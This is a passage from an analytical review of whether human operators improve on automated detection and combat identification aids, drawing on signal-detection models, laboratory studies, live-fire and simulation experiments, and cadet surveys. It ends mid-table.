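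The way a team works can lead the human and the machine to make the same errors. *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (2026) notes that assistance can leave people's average accuracy unchanged while making them less useful as a check. Suppose a machine is 90% accurate, and an analyst working alone is 80% accurate whether the machine is right or wrong. After seeing the machine's answers, the analyst gets 86% right where the machine is right but only 26% where it is wrong. The analyst's overall accuracy is still 80%, but the share of the machine's errors they catch has fallen from 80% to 26%.

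### Information the machine lacks

The clearest case for an override comes from the psychologist Paul Meehl. He imagined a formula that predicts, from someone's habits, that they will probably go to the cinema tonight. Anyone who knows that the person has just broken a leg should ignore the formula, however accurate it usually is, because the injury is decisive and the formula has no input for it.

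In target identification, a broken leg might be a radio message that friendly troops are driving a captured enemy vehicle back to base. The software can classify the vehicle perfectly and still be wrong about whose it is. An operator who hears the message can correct that error, even with a d′ far below the machine's, because the message supplies information that the image lacks. If the operator's only source is an approval screen showing the image that the software has already analysed, they will have few broken legs to notice.

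Operators can also see exceptions that aren't there. Suppose a machine identifies 950 of 1,000 objects correctly, and 5 of its 50 errors are captured vehicles. An operator who hears about 4 of them over the radio can correct those 4 errors. But if the same radio traffic leads the operator to invent exceptions for just 1% of the machine's correct answers, the team loses 9 or 10. Dawes, Faust and Meehl reported this pattern among clinicians. It suggests allowing overrides only for specific kinds of information, although a strict list would exclude real exceptions that nobody anticipated.

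Private information is usually less decisive than a broken leg, and people may misjudge how private it is. Amin and colleagues model a human and a machine that draw clues from a common pool. The overlap is the share of the machine's clues that the human already has. The human in their model treats the machine's answer as independent confirmation, a common mistake called correlation neglect. For example, an analyst who suspects that an object is a launcher because of its outline becomes more confident when the software labels it a launcher, even though the software relied on the same outline.

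The damage depends on the overlap. Amin and colleagues consider a case where the human's clues are as informative as the background knowledge everyone starts with. By their formulas, with a 10% overlap, the assisted human does better than either the human or the machine alone until the machine's evidence is 5.7 times as precise as the human's (precision is one divided by the variance of the errors). With a 45% overlap, the machine alone does best once its evidence is about 1.5 times as precise. With a 67% overlap, the assisted human does best only while the machine's evidence is between 0.7 and 1.1 times as precise as the human's, and above 75% the assisted human is never best.

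Amin and colleagues conclude that automation eventually outperforms human-machine teams if machines keep improving and people don't get better at using them. In the same model, a person who correctly accounted for the overlap between their own evidence and the machine's would always add some accuracy. The value of human overrides therefore depends mainly on whether training or better displays can teach operators which part of the machine's evidence is new to them. The model scores numerical estimates rather than yes-or-no identifications, so its exact thresholds shouldn't be applied to targeting.

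### Being better on some types of object

A human override can add accuracy if the human is better than the machine at some types of case, even if the human has no extra information. Donahue, Chouldechova and Kenthapadi (2022), in *Human-Algorithm Collaboration*, divide cases into types and consider how much weight the final decision gives the human on each. They prove that complementarity, meaning that the team is more accurate than either the human or the machine alone, is impossible if one of the two is at least as good as the other on every type, or if the human's weight is the same on every type.

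They illustrate this with invented figures for a doctor and an algorithm grading the severity of a disease. The doctor is off by 0.75 grades on average and the algorithm by 0.5. There are two equally common types of patient.

| Doctor's error on each type | Algorithm's error on each type | Doctor's weight on each type | Team's average error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.00 and 0.50 | 0.35 and 0.65 | 90% and 10% | 0.79 |
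| 1.00 and 0.50 | 0.35 and 0.65 | 25% and 75% | 0.53 |
| 1.15 and 0.35 | 0.20 and 0.80 | 25% and 75% | 0.45 |

In the top row, the doctor's judgment gets more weight where the algorithm is better, and the team is less accurate than either alone. In the middle row, the weights are sensible, but the team is still less accurate than the algorithm because the doctor and the algorithm don't differ enough. The team is more accurate than both only in the bottom row, where their strengths differ sharply.

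The ideal signal-detection team uses the same weights on every object and still beats both members. This seems to contradict the result about constant weights, but Donahue and colleagues assume that the team's error on each type lies between the human's and the machine's. Pooling graded evidence can break that assumption because independent noise partly cancels. An operator who accepts or rejects finished answers gets little of this cancellation, so the Donahue model is probably the better guide to most approval and veto arrangements.

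They also prove that a team that beats both its members overall must do no better than the unaided human on at least one type of case. A team might therefore identify vehicles better overall but do worse than an unaided analyst on buses, for example.

### Knowing when to override

The operator also has to know when to override the machine. Well-calibrated confidence, where operators who say they are 95% sure are right 95% of the time, is not enough. *A No Free Lunch Theorem for Human-AI Collaboration* (Peng, Garg and Kleinberg, 2024) proves that any fixed rule that uses only the operator's and the machine's calibrated probabilities will in some situations be less accurate than either the operator or the machine alone, unless it essentially always follows the same one.

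In a made-up example, an operator is 95% sure about each of 1,000 objects and is right about 950 of them, so their confidence is perfectly calibrated on average. The machine gives the same answer on 960 of the objects, and the operator is right about 940 of those. An override is possible only on the 40 where they disagree, and there the operator is right about only 10, or 25%.

The theorem makes an exception when a calibrated operator is completely certain, because following them is then always safe. This suggests giving people the narrow job of catching obvious mistakes. Peng and colleagues note that teams can also do better with data on how the human's and the machine's answers together relate to the truth. An army could collect this data by scoring both on the same labelled objects before deployment, although it would become less useful when the enemy or the terrain changed.

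Recent work suggests that the main difficulty is often knowing which cases to override. Xu, Dahmani and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, found that people were right and the machine wrong on 8.9% of items. Always choosing correctly between the two would have added 8.9 points to the machine's accuracy of 68.9%. Choosing by confidence added 0.4 points, because the machine was about as confident when wrong as when right. *Beyond Accuracy* (2025) compared machines that were all 66% accurate. People were more likely to beat both their own unaided score and the machine's when the machine's confidence better separated right answers from wrong ones.

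An operator may not know how good the machine is, for instance when it meets a new type of vehicle. In *Robust Human-AI Complementarity under Uncertainty*, Byun and Wilder (2026) found that a person can still be sure of gaining from a machine of uncertain quality if it is at least somewhat informative and its errors don't tend to go in the same direction as the person's. If the errors are positively correlated, a guaranteed gain requires a better machine or a worse human. In forecasting and social science data, they found that people's errors and language models' errors were positively correlated. They compare the team with the human alone, so a team with a guaranteed gain may still be less accurate than the machine alone.

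### Setting the machine's threshold for the team

Sorkin and Woods (1985), in *Systems with Human Monitors*, showed that the setting at which a machine performs best alone is generally not the best setting for a human-machine team, although engineers usually tune machines that way. They modelled factories, cockpits and control rooms where an automatic monitor raises an alarm and a person then investigates. They treated the monitor and the person as noisy detectors with partly correlated errors.

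In a simplified example, a machine and a reviewer make independent errors and each have a d′ of 2. Half the objects are targets, and the reviewer sees only those the machine flags. The machine alone is most accurate with a neutral threshold, at 84.1%. Adding an ideal reviewer raises accuracy to 87.2%. Lowering the machine's threshold by half a standard deviation reduces its accuracy alone to 81.2% but raises the team's to 88.8%, because the reviewer can correct false alarms but not misses.

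The looser setting also sends the reviewer 62% of the objects instead of 50%. Sorkin and Woods stress that the best threshold depends on the person's workload and monitoring strategy. An overloaded reviewer may do better with fewer, more reliable alarms. A software update that improves the machine's own score could therefore make the team worse, and a programme office would notice only if it tested the machine and reviewer together.

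### Fatigue, trust and changing reliance

These models mostly treat the operator's skill and habits as fixed numbers. *A Framework of Automation Use* (Dzindolet, Beck and colleagues, 2001), written for the US Army, lists influences that change them, including fatigue, the number of other tasks, trust in the aid and the rewards for good performance. People may put in less effort because they feel the machine shares the responsibility. Repeated false alarms can lead them to ignore the next warning. Dzindolet and colleagues also found that people relied on the aid too much when they saw its answer before giving their own, and too little when they answered first and later chose whose answers to rely on.

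Small changes of this kind can reverse a prediction. The ideally cautious operator in the first table corrects 17% of the errors of a 95% machine and spoils 0.45% of its right answers, for a gain of 0.4 points. If fatigue halves the errors the operator catches but not the answers they spoil, the whole gain disappears. If fatigue halves both, half the gain remains. The formulas don't determine which will happen, and a two-hour trial with fresh volunteers may not show it either. An operator whose machine errs once a week also gets little practice at catching errors, so h and w may get worse as a improves.

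## Laboratory detection tasks with aids of known reliability

Psychologists can measure overrides directly by giving volunteers an aid with a preset error rate. Because the psychologists know which of the aid's answers are wrong, they can count how many wrong answers the volunteers correct and how many right answers they change to wrong ones. They also know how accurate the aid is on its own. Most of the volunteers are students looking at simple pictures.

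### Camouflaged soldiers

By 2001 engineers had designed two systems to stop gunners from shooting at their own side. The gunner sends a microwave or laser signal at a possible target, and a returned signal identifies it as a friend. *Predicting misuse and disuse of combat identification systems* (Dzindolet et al., 2001), a study with US Army involvement, examined whether people would rely on such aids too much or too little. The researchers showed 91 college students 226 photographs of terrain at Fort Sill, an Army post in Oklahoma. About half of the photographs contained one soldier, camouflaged to some degree.

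Each photograph stayed on the screen for about three quarters of a second. Students with an aid then saw the output of a "contrast detector", a red circle for "present" or a green one for "absent", and gave their own answer with no time limit. The detector was right 90%, 75% or 60% of the time, depending on the group. The students' chance of error was .27 when the detector was wrong and .13 when it was right. At each level of reliability, students were more likely to err when the detector was wrong, so Dzindolet and colleagues concluded that automation bias was more prevalent than algorithm aversion.

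Those two rates allow a rough comparison with the detector alone. With a detector that is right 90% of the time, for example, the students' error rate would be 0.9 × 13% + 0.1 × 27%, or about 14%. The table gives errors per 100 photographs.

| Detector's reliability | Errors by the detector alone | Errors by student plus detector | Right verdicts the student spoils | Wrong verdicts the student accepts |
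|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 10 | 14.4 | 11.7 | 2.7 |
| 75% | 25 | 16.5 | 9.75 | 6.75 |
| 60% | 40 | 18.6 | 7.8 | 10.8 |

On these figures, the students greatly improve a poor detector's accuracy but reduce a good one's, with the crossover at a reliability of about 85%. The override formula gives the same result. The students overrode 73% of the machine's wrong verdicts and 13% of its right ones, a ratio of 5.6, which is high enough to improve on a machine that is 80% reliable but not on one that is 90% reliable.

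The last two columns also complicate the conclusion about automation bias. Operators were about twice as likely to make a mistake when the detector was wrong as when it was right. But a 90% accurate detector is right nine times for every time it is wrong, so operators would make more than four times as many errors by overriding correct verdicts as by trusting wrong ones. An army that trained operators to be more suspicious of a good detector could therefore be addressing the smaller source of error.

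This is only an illustration, partly because the rates pool three groups, and people with a 90% detector may behave differently from people with a 60% one. The students also rated their confidence, and Dzindolet and colleagues calculated error as one minus the area under the resulting ROC curve, not as the share of wrong answers. That area is the chance that someone rates a random photograph with a soldier above a random one without. Ranking two photographs this way is easier than judging one at a time. If the students' evidence followed bell curves and their thresholds were neutral, the matching yes-or-no error rates would be about 33% and 21%, and the crossover would fall to about 76%. A 90% detector would do better alone with either measure of error.

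### When the advice came after the answer

In related experiments with the same kind of photographs, students gave their own answer before seeing the detector's. After 200 photographs, some of them learned how many errors they and the detector had made. The students then chose whether their own answers or the detector's would earn them cafeteria coupons, at 50 cents for each correct answer on ten randomly chosen photographs. Dzindolet and colleagues report that 81% of the students who knew the detector had done far better still chose their own answers.

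The students had little at stake, since one who was right 80% of the time gave up only 50 cents on average by turning down a detector that was right 90% of the time. In one of the experiments, about a sixth of the students with an automated aid said they felt obliged to rely on themselves, for example because earning coupons by their own work seemed fairer. An operator deciding whether to fire would presumably care less about doing the work unaided.

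It seems more likely that the students made this choice because they overrated themselves than because they had a low opinion of machines. Before starting, they expected the detector to make about 14 errors in 200 photographs and a fellow student to make about 46. Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky (2026) similarly found that people in an online fact-checking experiment gave too little weight to AI predictions, mostly because they were overconfident in their own information. Feedback about the detector's better record reduced the problem in a later version of the soldier task.

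The two sets of soldier experiments differ in the kind of choice students made as well as in the order of events. In the first, students could use the aid's verdict on each photograph as they saw fit. In the second, they made one all-or-nothing choice about whether their own answers or the aid's would count, which is more like deciding whether to switch a system on. So it isn't clear that showing the advice later would by itself turn automation bias into algorithm aversion.

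### A 93% accurate aid

Bartlett and McCarley tested people against the benchmark strategies described in the previous section. They recruited 113 adults for three experiments. The task was to decide whether a square of random dots was mostly blue or mostly orange, when the real split was about 52 to 48. The volunteers did 100 trials alone and 100 with an aid. The researchers told them the aid was right 93% of the time, and they learned after every trial whether their answer was correct.

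Participants working alone were right about 84% of the time. With the aid, they correctly identified 89% to 90% of the orange squares and mistook 8% to 10% of the blue ones for orange, for an overall accuracy of about 90%. They would have scored 93% by always following the aid's suggestion. An ideal team of the same people and the same aid would have been right about 96% of the time.

In two of the experiments, the aid also gave a number showing how strong its evidence was. The volunteers did no better with this number than without it, although in theory it should have helped a lot. They could have made some use of it with a simple rule, such as following the aid when the number was high and their own eyes when it was low. Bartlett and McCarley suspect that people ignored the number to save effort. Adding a points score in the third experiment made no detectable difference either.

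Two explanations of the overrides fit the results about equally well. The first is that people lean towards the aid's answer, but only about half as far as they should. The second is that each person accepts the aid's answer in a fixed share of disagreements, ranging from almost none for some people to almost all for others. This matters for targeting because under the first explanation people mainly overrule the machine when their own evidence is strong, while under the second they do so just as often when it is weak. Bartlett and McCarley favour the first, largely because it would be odd if people had no common tendency.

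Two features of the design favored the team. The experimenters generated the aid's evidence at random, so its errors were independent of the volunteers' errors, and the volunteers knew the aid's true reliability. But a square of dots could not contain a rare, decisive fact, like the broken leg in Meehl's example, that would justify overriding the aid.

### More reliable aids, less efficient people

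In a 2020 follow-up, *Ironic efficiency in automation-aided signal detection*, Bartlett and McCarley gave people aids that were right 60%, 85% or 96% of the time. The two better aids improved people's discrimination, and the 60% aid did not. But people fell well short of the best performance possible with the two better aids, and came close to the best possible only with the 60% aid.

If people always gave an aid too little weight, they would lose more accuracy with a reliable aid than with a poor one. Someone who is right 84% of the time alone, and who ignored an aid that is right 60% of the time, would score less than one percentage point below ideal teamwork, because the aid has so little to offer. The shortfall would be about 8 points if the ignored aid were right 85% of the time, and about 14 points if it were right 96% of the time.

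In *Leaving money on the table*, Munoz Gomez Andrade, Bartlett and colleagues (2025) repeated the finding with 127 people and varied the difficulty of the task. People fell furthest below the ideal when the aid was most reliable and when the task was hardest. They didn't increase their reliance on the aid enough as it got better or as their own judgment got worse.

A person can use an aid inefficiently and still be accurate. Someone who wastes much of the value of an aid that is 96% reliable can still do better than someone with an aid that is 85% reliable. But as the aid gets more reliable, the team's score rises less than the aid's.

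Other laboratory results are mostly similar. *Supporting detection of hostile intentions*, a paper on automated help in a dynamic decision task, reports that teams typically score somewhere between the person alone and the automation alone. In *Benchmarking automation-aided performance in a forensic face matching task*, Bartlett, Carragher and colleagues reanalysed five experiments in which people compared pairs of faces with advice from a facial recognition system. The assisted people were consistently less accurate than the system alone. These tasks therefore often show augmentation but rarely complementarity.

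### Knives and guns in X-ray images

Coloured-dot tasks differ greatly from target identification. Baggage screening is closer, because the screener has to find an object of a known type in a cluttered picture. In *Measuring the Efficiency of Automation-Aided Performance in a Simulated Baggage Screening Task*, Boskemper, Bartlett and McCarley (2021) asked people to look for a knife in coloured X-ray images, with and without a 93% accurate aid.

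The volunteers performed about as well as if they had flipped a coin whenever they disagreed with the aid, which would put the team's accuracy halfway between the person's and the aid's. Performance in the dot experiments was closer to that of a better strategy, in which people follow the aid in 93% of disagreements. Perhaps people trust their own judgement more with a picture of a bag than with coloured noise, though the experiments don't test that.

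Boskemper and colleagues also varied when the aid's advice appeared, how certain the volunteers were about what to look for, and how often a knife was present. These changes made little difference. The timing result suggests that the reversal in the soldier experiments was due more to the all-or-nothing choice than to the order of the person's answer and the aid's advice.

Zhou (2026), in *Human–AI Collaboration in Automated X-Ray Screening*, simulated a subway checkpoint where 30% of bags held a forbidden item such as a gun or scissors. Students at Tsinghua University in Beijing had nine seconds for each image. Each student worked with a machine that was right 70%, 80% or 90% of the time. With a simple alarm that showed either "Danger" or "Safe", the teams beat the machine at every level, but by less and less:

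| Machine's reliability | d′ of the machine alone | d′ of student plus machine (approximate) | Gain over the machine |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 1.05 | 1.8 | 70% |
| 80% | 1.68 | 2.4 | 41% |
| 90% | 2.56 | 2.8 | 11% |

This is one of the few laboratory results in which people improved on a machine that was 90% reliable. But the same students did worse than that machine when its alarm had two extra messages, "Warning" and "Possible safe", for less certain cases. Their average d′ was then 1.87, compared with 2.56 for the machine alone. If half the bags had held a forbidden item, those scores would mean roughly 83% and 90% correct. Zhou suggests that the extra messages caused confusion when the machine was nearly always right anyway.

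The study had six students at each level of reliability, too few to support much, since one or two unusual people could change an average considerably. Zhou also excluded one participant for scoring below the machine, reasoning that he must have misunderstood or ignored the instructions. He may have, but a study like this needs to count people who make the machine's results worse, and removing him makes the teams look better.

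Zhou did not test the students without an aid either, but estimates that most had an unaided d′ of about 2. If that is right, students with the 70% machine did worse than they would have done alone, even though they beat the machine by the widest margin. A large gain over a weak machine could therefore arise simply because the person is better than the machine and partly resisted its bad advice.

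### Why people miss rare machine errors

All these aids make mistakes often enough for people to get used to the mistakes. An aid that is right 93% of the time makes about seven mistakes in 100 trials. A machine that is right 99.9% of the time makes one in 1,000, so an operator who spends 30 seconds on each object would see about one mistake per eight-hour shift.

Someone who expects the machine to be right has good reason to look less carefully. *Transparent Automated Advice to Mitigate the Impact of Variation in Automation Reliability* describes engineering models in which people attend to information according to how useful they expect it to be and how much effort it takes to get. In these models, checking a nearly perfect machine is seldom worth the effort. Agarwal and colleagues found that people put in less effort when the AI's prediction was confident. This suggests that operators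 correct a smaller share of errors as the machine improves, whereas the simplest version of the override formula treats that share as constant.

Dzindolet and colleagues describe flight-simulation experiments from the 1990s in which participants flew manually while also watching an automated system for failures. The automation was right 87.5% of the time for some participants and 56.25% for others, and for the rest it switched between the two rates every ten minutes. People relied on it too heavily when its reliability stayed constant, even at 56.25%, but monitored it properly when its reliability varied. The problem also disappeared when monitoring was their only task. So a machine with constant reliability may make people less attentive even if it is not especially accurate.

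Medical research partly supports this. According to *Artificial intelligence, bias and clinical safety*, people are least likely to catch a system's errors when it has generally been reliable, when they are doing several things at once and when they are near the end of a shift. In an experiment on prescribing software, *Automation bias in electronic prescribing*, people missed dangerous prescriptions when the software gave no alert and followed incorrect alerts. But interruptions and more complex tasks did not increase these errors, so workload may matter less than the flight simulations suggest. The paper also concludes that attempts to make people check automated advice have had little success.

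Screeners also tend to miss more targets when targets are rare. Suppose a screener has a d′ of 2 and wants to make as few mistakes as possible. If half the bags contain a weapon, the best threshold catches 84% of the weapons. If only one bag in 100 does, the best threshold catches about 10%, because nearly every suspicious shape is harmless and flagging them all would cause too many false alarms. A real screener should flag bags much more readily than that, since missing a gun is much worse than opening a suitcase. But someone who has seen hundreds of harmless bags in a row will tend to become more reluctant to flag one, without noticing the change.

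Both kinds of rarity can occur together. A border officer checking a facial recognition system's matches may see very few impostors, and the system will miss only some of those. Mueller (2024), in *Automated face recognition assists with low prevalence face identity mismatches*, notes that people find it surprisingly hard to correct such systems, although some of the errors are obvious to humans. An analyst reviewing strike proposals is in a similar position if the software is good and the enemy seldom uses decoys.

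Rare errors are also hard to study in experiments. In the soldier study, each student with the 90% reliable detector saw it make about 23 errors. To see as many from a 99.9% reliable detector, each student would have had to view about 23,000 photographs. Experimenters therefore use less reliable aids, and probably overestimate how often an operator would catch the errors of a very reliable one.

### Trained operators and higher stakes

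Professionals may use aids differently from students. In *Expertise, Automation and Trust in X-Ray Screening of Cabin Baggage*, certified airport screeners had a d′ of 2.31 and novices 1.32. An aid improved the novices' detection but not the screeners'. The difference between the two groups' gains narrowly missed statistical significance, so it is only suggestive. Whether the screeners were right to ignore the aid depends on whether it was better than they were. In a mammogram study recounted in *Augmentation or erosion?*, wrong suggestions misled even very experienced radiologists, though less often than inexperienced ones.

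Higher stakes could increase or decrease reliance on the machine. Dzindolet and colleagues expected soldiers in combat to work harder and rely on the machine less, which would make algorithm aversion the bigger danger. They mentioned interviews in which Gulf War soldiers said they had turned their automated systems off. But under their framework, tired people with several jobs to do should rely on the machine more, and soldiers are often both motivated and exhausted. They called for experiments in more combat-like conditions that vary the consequences of success and failure.

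A 45-minute session also cannot show what people learn over months. An analyst who uses the same software for a year might notice that it keeps mistaking hay balers for rocket launchers, and could then overrule it in those cases and almost no others. The volunteers in the dot experiments could not have learned such a pattern, because the aid's errors were random.

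## Combat identification simulations and survey experiments

Military researchers have run experiments in which people decide whether to shoot a figure on a screen or on a firing range, or whether an aircraft is hostile. These tasks are closer to combat than coloured dots are, but most of the studies only compare people with and without an aid, which can show augmentation but not complementarity. In some studies, the aid's setup makes it possible to calculate how it would have scored alone.

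### Aids that recognise only friends

Like the signalling systems for gunners described earlier, most of the aids in these experiments detect friends, not enemies. The aid sends a signal, and if the target carries a transponder, a small radio that answers automatically, the aid reports "friend". If nothing answers, it reports "unknown", which could mean an enemy, a civilian or a friend whose transponder has a flat battery. Armies also use blue-force tracking, a map that shows where friendly forces are. Its users have to infer that someone in a place where the map shows no friendly forces is probably not a friend.

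In *Comparison of Identify-Friend-Foe and Blue-Force Tracking Decision Support for Combat Identification*, Bryant and Smith (2011) tested both kinds of aid for the Canadian defence research agency. Their 24 volunteers, from the agency and local universities, guarded a checkpoint in a modified commercial shooting game. Figures walked past one at a time, and the volunteers had to shoot the enemies, who differed from friends in their weapons, uniforms and way of walking, and in whether they were aiming a rifle. Each volunteer did the task without an aid, with a rifle light that turned blue for friends, and with a hand-held map of friendly positions.

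Both aids raised the hit rate, lowered the false-alarm rate and raised d′, all by statistically significant amounts. The two aids did not differ significantly from each other on any of these measures. The hit rate was fairly high even without an aid, perhaps partly because the instructions said that the enemies were planning to attack an orphanage. Bryant and Smith stressed the urgency because people in pilot studies had been overly cautious for fear of shooting friends.

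The experiment did not test a machine acting alone. However, both aids worked perfectly and every figure was either a friend or an enemy, so a machine that shot whenever the light stayed dark would have made no identification errors, and the volunteers could at best have matched it. On a real street, the same machine would shoot every civilian, because civilians don't carry transponders. By including no civilians, the experiment left out the cases in which a person would be most useful.

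### A map that was ten seconds out of date

In a second experiment, also with 24 volunteers, Bryant and Smith gave everyone the map and varied how current it was. The map showed friends' positions in real time in the first and last blocks of trials, and with a ten-second delay in the two middle blocks. The volunteers knew about the delay only in the second of the two delayed blocks.

The volunteers shot significantly more friends when the map was late, whether or not they knew about the delay. They still hit more than 90% of the enemies in every block. A friend who has been walking for ten seconds is now standing where the map shows nobody, and so probably looked like an enemy to volunteers who trusted the map. Users who know about the delay still don't know where the friend is now. They would have to project each dot forward along its path, or ignore the map and rely on uniforms and weapons.

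This is only weak evidence that warnings don't help, because the warned block always came after the unwarned one. By then the volunteers had used the late map for a whole block and may have already noticed the delay or formed habits that the warning did not change. The experiment had no block without a map, so it can't show whether a late map is worse than none. It also had no condition in which the machine worked alone.

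The d′ scores did not fall significantly, even though false alarms rose and hits stayed about the same. When people are nearly always right, a few shots can change d′ a lot, so the study could easily have missed a real drop in a group this small. Bryant and Smith note that real tracking systems typically run several minutes late, so a ten-second delay is optimistic.

### Live fire in poor light

In *The Effects of Degraded Vision and Automatic Combat Identification Reliability on Infantry*, Kogler (2003) had twelve US military police fire real rifles and ammunition at pop-up targets 75 to 200 metres away. This was partly a response to the call for more combat-like tests that followed the camouflaged-soldier experiments. In each run, five friendly targets in standard US camouflage and ten enemy targets in a tiger-stripe pattern appeared for three or four seconds each. The soldiers wore goggles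 that let through 75%, 10% or 2% of the light, and the darkest goggles made conditions close to those at dusk.

The soldiers fired with no aid, with an aid that recognised all five friends, and with one that recognised only three of them. Kogler calls the last aid 60% reliable, but it also correctly reported "unknown" for all ten enemies, so it was right about 13 of the 15 targets. The soldiers knew in advance which aid they had.

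The table shows how many friends the soldiers fired at, out of 60 in each cell. It also shows the result if a machine had fired at every target the imperfect aid labeled "unknown".

| Light through the goggles | Soldier, no aid | Soldier with imperfect aid | Firing at every "unknown" from the imperfect aid | Soldier with perfect aid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 75% | 20 | 9 | 24 | 0 |
| 10% | 22 | 12 | 24 | 0 |
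| 2% | 41 | 17 | 24 | 0 |

Even the imperfect aid more than halved the number of friends the soldiers fired at, from 83 to 38 out of 180. They missed 13% of the enemies with no aid, 12% with the imperfect aid and 9% with the perfect one, but these differences could be due to chance. Querying a target took 1.9 seconds on average, yet the soldiers first fired at an enemy after 3.3 seconds with an aid and 3.4 without. Kogler suggests that the aid's answer made the remaining decision quicker.

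Kogler did not test the machine alone, but the rule of firing at every "unknown" is a reasonable stand-in. With the imperfect aid, the rule fires at 72 friends and misses no enemies. The soldiers fired at 38 friends, 34 fewer than the rule, but missed 44 enemies. The rule therefore makes fewer errors, 72 against 82, but the soldiers do better if shooting a friend is more than about 1.3 times as bad as missing an enemy. Most armies would probably say it is. The study is therefore some of the better evidence for a human check, although Kogler did not make this calculation.

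The soldiers contributed less as the light got worse. Nobody fired at more than two friends in any run with the imperfect aid, which suggests that they fired only at friends the aid had failed to recognise. On that assumption, soldiers in the clearest goggles spared 15 of the 24 unrecognised friends and missed 16 enemies. In the darkest goggles they spared only 7 of 24 and missed 14 enemies, so shooting a friend would have to be twice as bad as missing an enemy for their involvement to be worthwhile. This fits the theory that an override adds accuracy when the person has information the machine lacks, since the aid could not detect uniforms and soldiers in the darkest goggles could hardly see them.

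With the perfect aid, neither the soldiers nor the rule would have fired at any friends, but the soldiers missed 32 enemies.

The test limits these comparisons in several ways. Some of the misses were probably targets that dropped out of sight before the soldier fired, and a real autonomous gun would miss some targets too. The test included no civilians, and the rule would have shot them if it had. Twelve soldiers is a small sample given how much they differed. Without an aid, one fired at 14 of the 15 friends and another fired at only one.

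Kogler also warns that an aid that works on the range can fail in combat. Testers had earlier put the real device's reliability at nearly 99%, but that figure doesn't cover allies without transponders, damaged equipment or dead batteries.

### Telling people how reliable the aid is

Soldiers in the field may have to guess how often their aid will fail to recognise a friend, whereas those in the live-fire study knew. Bryant (2009) summarises experiments on this by Wang, Jamieson and Hollands in *Combat Identification (15au)*, the final report of a Canadian research project. The experiments were published that year under the title *Trust and reliance on an automated combat identification system*. Participants used a simulated rifle-mounted aid that could recognise only friends.

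People had trouble estimating the aid's reliability from experience. They tended to trust an aid they believed was reliable and to rely on an aid they trusted, but the direct link between believed reliability and reliance was weak. When Wang, Jamieson and Hollands told them the aid's true reliability, they trusted and relied on it more appropriately.

To define "appropriate", the researchers calculated how ready an ideal participant would be to shoot, given the aid's reliability, the share of targets that were enemies and the rewards for each outcome. They then compared participants' actual readiness with this ideal.

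To see why the aid's reliability matters, suppose it reports "unknown" for 100 people, of whom 80 are enemies and 20 are friends with broken transponders. A soldier looking at them can tell friends from enemies with a d′ of 2.

| How the soldier decides | Enemies missed | Friends shot | Total errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ignores the aid and uses a neutral threshold | 12.7 | 3.2 | 15.9 |
| Adjusts ideally for the 80% chance of an enemy | 3.6 | 7.6 | 11.2 |
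| Shoots everyone the aid calls "unknown" | 0 | 20 | 20 |

The soldier who adjusts ideally makes fewer errors overall than either the soldier who ignores the aid or the aid alone, but shoots more than twice as many friends as the soldier who ignores the aid. The threshold in the middle row is ideal only if shooting a friend is exactly as bad as missing an enemy. If it is four times as bad, the ideal threshold is the neutral one in the top row. An army that tells its soldiers how reliable the aid is therefore also needs to tell them how to weigh the two errors. Otherwise, they may rely on the aid "appropriately" by a standard the army doesn't hold.

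Wang, Jamieson and Hollands measured how well people used the aid, which is different from whether people improve on it. According to Bryant, a follow-up experiment tested ways of displaying the aid's reliability. People separated friends from enemies better when a symbol faded as reliability fell, and they relied on the aid more appropriately when the display showed the aid's answer and reliability together. Showing the strength of the aid's evidence as a number made no difference in the dot experiments described earlier, so a display may need to be readable at a glance to help.

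Hollands later worked on a different aid, which detects possible targets automatically. In Motherboard's *Can Soldiers Trust Guns That Tell Them Where to Shoot*, he reported that people who knew about the detector's bias were more likely to identify targets in line with that bias. The comparison was again with unaided people, and people detected targets much better with the detector than without it, whatever its bias.

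Briefings can change how readily people judge someone hostile, even when they have no automated aid. In another experiment from the Canadian project, 28 army reservists patrolled a simulated village and decided whether the people they met were friendly, neutral or hostile. When the instructions mentioned a general threat, the reservists reported more hostile contacts and mistook friendly or neutral people for enemies slightly more often, but they did not become significantly better at spotting real enemies. A threat warning may therefore lead a human reviewer to approve more of a machine's false alarms.

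The project was also meant to include a test in a field exercise, but Bryant dropped it because no exercise allowed enough experimental control. Organisers were reluctant to change training plans for a researcher. At a 2008 exercise in Florida that he considered, the forward air controllers, who make many of the key identification decisions, were helping to run the event and produced no data.

### West Point cadets and civilians identifying aircraft

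In *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026), Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin asked whether future army officers respond to AI advice differently from civilians. In May 2025 they surveyed 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy, and compared them with 702 civilians of similar age and education from an earlier study by Horowitz and Kahn.

The earlier study, *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2024), surveyed 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, Japan, Russia and China. People were more likely to change their answers when the survey described the adviser as well tested. Automation bias was most common among people with a little knowledge of AI, and less common among those with almost none or a lot.

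In both surveys, participants decided whether an aircraft belonged to their own country or an adversary by checking its wing taper, wing tips and tail against a guide. After five practice rounds, they judged ten aircraft, with seven or ten seconds for each. In the five easy rounds, they could see enough to identify the aircraft correctly, while the hard rounds sometimes hid one of the three features completely.

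After each answer, participants usually received a recommendation from an AI or a human analyst, and could then keep or change their answer. The survey described the adviser either as extensively tested or as still undergoing testing. The recommendation was actually right or wrong at random.

Kahn and colleagues report that cadets showed automation bias in 3.9% of the easy trials with AI advice, compared with 9.0% for civilians. They report algorithm aversion in 44.4% of trials for cadets and 45.1% for civilians. They conclude that West Point's training may make people less likely to accept wrong advice without making them more willing to accept right advice.

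### What the aversion figure counts

The 45% figure almost certainly includes many people who agreed with the AI. Kahn and colleagues counted someone as following the advice only if they changed their answer to match it. A cadet who correctly identified an aircraft as friendly, got the same answer from the AI and kept that answer would therefore count as having rejected correct advice.

The trial counts support this reading. Each person judged five easy aircraft, and four of the nine equally likely conditions involved AI advice. That should produce about 524 trials for the cadets and 1,560 for the civilians. The reported totals are close, at 516 and 1,592, so they appear to include every easy trial with AI advice, whether or not the advice contradicted the person's first answer.

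The same problem makes automation bias look rarer than it was, because about half of those trials had correct advice and so couldn't show it. Using only the trials with wrong advice, a regression by Kahn and colleagues estimated automation bias at 8.3% for cadets and 18.2% for civilians. Both rates were about twice the headline figures, though cadets still did much better than civilians.

A better measure would include only the trials in which the AI contradicted the person. The published figures don't include this measure but allow a rough estimate. During practice, cadets identified 77% of the aircraft correctly and civilians 52%. The last two rows of the table assume that their first answers in the easy rounds were as accurate as in practice and that half the advice was right.

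| | Cadets | Civilians |
|---|---|---|
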